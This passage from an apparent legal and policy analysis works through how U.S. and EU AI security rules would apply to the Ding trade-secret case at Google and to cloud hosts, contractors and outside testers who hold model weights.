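Prosecutors also described Google's controls at the time. Employees needed two-factor authentication, and Google logged certain data transfers. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as a badge scan in one place and a login from another. Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work required access. A security standard might well have required all of these measures, but they did not detect the uploads.

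Google first noticed a later set of uploads, which Ding made from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his records after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up, and found the earlier uploads around December 29, about 19 months after the first one. Investigators also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge in the United States on days when he was in China.

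If a Google engineer did the same thing today, most of the instruments would not apply:

| Instrument | Duty on Google |
|---|---|
| Standard DFARS clauses | None: the files contained no government information |
| Google's OT | Unknown |
| Section 1513, once implemented | Possibly protection, on a broad reading |
| S. 5601, if passed | Possibly a report, if Google's deals are large enough |
| S. 4656, if passed | Possibly a report, if the secretary designates Google's model |
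| State laws | None: the files contained no weights |
| EU Article 55 | Possibly better protection of its infrastructure |
| House draft, if passed | None: nobody reached the weights |

Section 1513 covers "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of an AI system that the Pentagon acquires. According to the indictment, Google uses its chips to train and run its Gemini models. If the Pentagon has acquired a Gemini model, one could argue that the chip designs and cluster software are components involved in its development. Google could reply that Congress listed code, weights, methods and data, and that a chip manual is too remote from any particular model.

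S. 5601 would require contractors to report espionage and theft affecting the security of their models, according to The Vanguard USA. Stolen chip designs do not make a model easier to copy or alter, so Google might argue that this duty does not cover their theft. The bill's 72-hour duty might fit better because it covers any development that presents an acute national security risk.

Chhabria's ruling shows a problem with S. 4656. The bill would require developers to report within 72 hours any attempt by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information, including through an employee. Under the bill, Google would have had three days to judge whether a foreign adversary was involved. After an 11-day trial, a jury and a judge disagreed about the closely related question of whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government. A bill that required developers to report any serious theft, whoever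 was behind it, would be easier to follow.

Of the laws already in force, Article 55 fits best. It requires adequate protection of a model's physical infrastructure, and signatories of the Code of Practice must plan for malicious insiders. Google could argue that the law covers its data centers but not documents about them. The Commission could answer that detailed plans make a data center easier to attack, and ask why nobody noticed a year of uploads.

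An earlier report would probably not have helped much in Ding's case. A 72-hour deadline starting on December 29 would have ended on January 1, 2024. The FBI searched his home on January 6, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Google needed to discover the uploads sooner, and a reporting deadline alone would not have made that happen.

Trade secret law did apply, but it punished Ding, and prosecutors did not charge Google. The law gives developers only an indirect reason to protect their work. Federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a developer with very poor security could lose that protection. This incentive applies to training methods as well as weights, and to companies with or without Pentagon contracts. But "reasonable" is a modest standard, and Google's controls met it even though they missed the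 theft.

### Cloud hosts, contractors and outside testers

A developer may train and run its models on rented servers, sell them through other companies and let outsiders test them before release. Each arrangement can leave weights or sensitive documents with someone other than the developer.

The standard DFARS clauses apply to a cloud host only through the contractor that uses it, and they do little to protect a developer's weights stored there. Section 1513 would go further, because its requirements are also meant to cover companies that store or host AI for the Pentagon, as Crowell & Moring note.

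Suppose Amazon hosts the Pentagon's copy of Harrow's model under its own agreement with the Pentagon, and also hosts Harrow's public chatbot, which uses the same model. On the broad reading of "acquired", both copies are covered technology and Amazon could have to protect both. On the narrow reading, it would have to protect only the Pentagon's copy. A smaller cloud company that hosted the cluster for training Harrow's next model, but had no agreement with the Pentagon, would have no duty under section 1513 on either reading.

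Under the state laws and the House draft, the host would have no duty in either example unless it was a frontier developer. If one of the host's employees copied Harrow's unreleased weights, California could sue Harrow for failing to follow its own plan, but could not sue the host under SB 53. Article 55 gives Harrow a stronger reason to negotiate its agreement with the host well, because it requires Harrow to ensure adequate security for the infrastructure its model runs on, even if someone else owns that infrastructure.

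Section 1513 and S. 5601 could also bind defense contractors that build products on another company's model. A developer without its own Pentagon agreement would have duties only if a contractor passed them on through a flow-down clause.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the right-to-repair provisions in the Senate defense bill would give the government new rights but do not address how those rights would pass to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. An AI security clause with the same gap could fail to cover a developer whenever another company held the Pentagon contract.

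Outside testers are the hardest group for either route to reach. S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would count an agreement to evaluate an AI model as a covered contract. But it defines a covered contractor as a company that develops or provides a frontier model, so a company that only tests models would not have to report a theft. A cloud company that sold the Pentagon access to a frontier model would have to report one, because it provides the model.

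Section 1513 lists development, deployment, storage and hosting, but not testing. A tester would be a covered entity only if it also did one of the listed activities under an agreement with the Pentagon, for example by storing the weights on its own server. If Harrow, rather than the Pentagon, hired the tester, the tester would have no agreement with the Pentagon and section 1513 would not apply to it.

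How much this matters depends on what the tester receives. A tester who can only send questions to a model cannot directly copy its weights, but one with a full copy is as attractive a target as the developer and may have a much smaller security team. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

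Auditors would be another possible source of leaks under the House draft, as in Illinois. The draft would give them full access to a large developer's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

A law could close much of this gap by making the developer responsible for every copy of its weights, wherever it is held. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this by requiring signatories to keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, which would include a host's data center and a tester's server.
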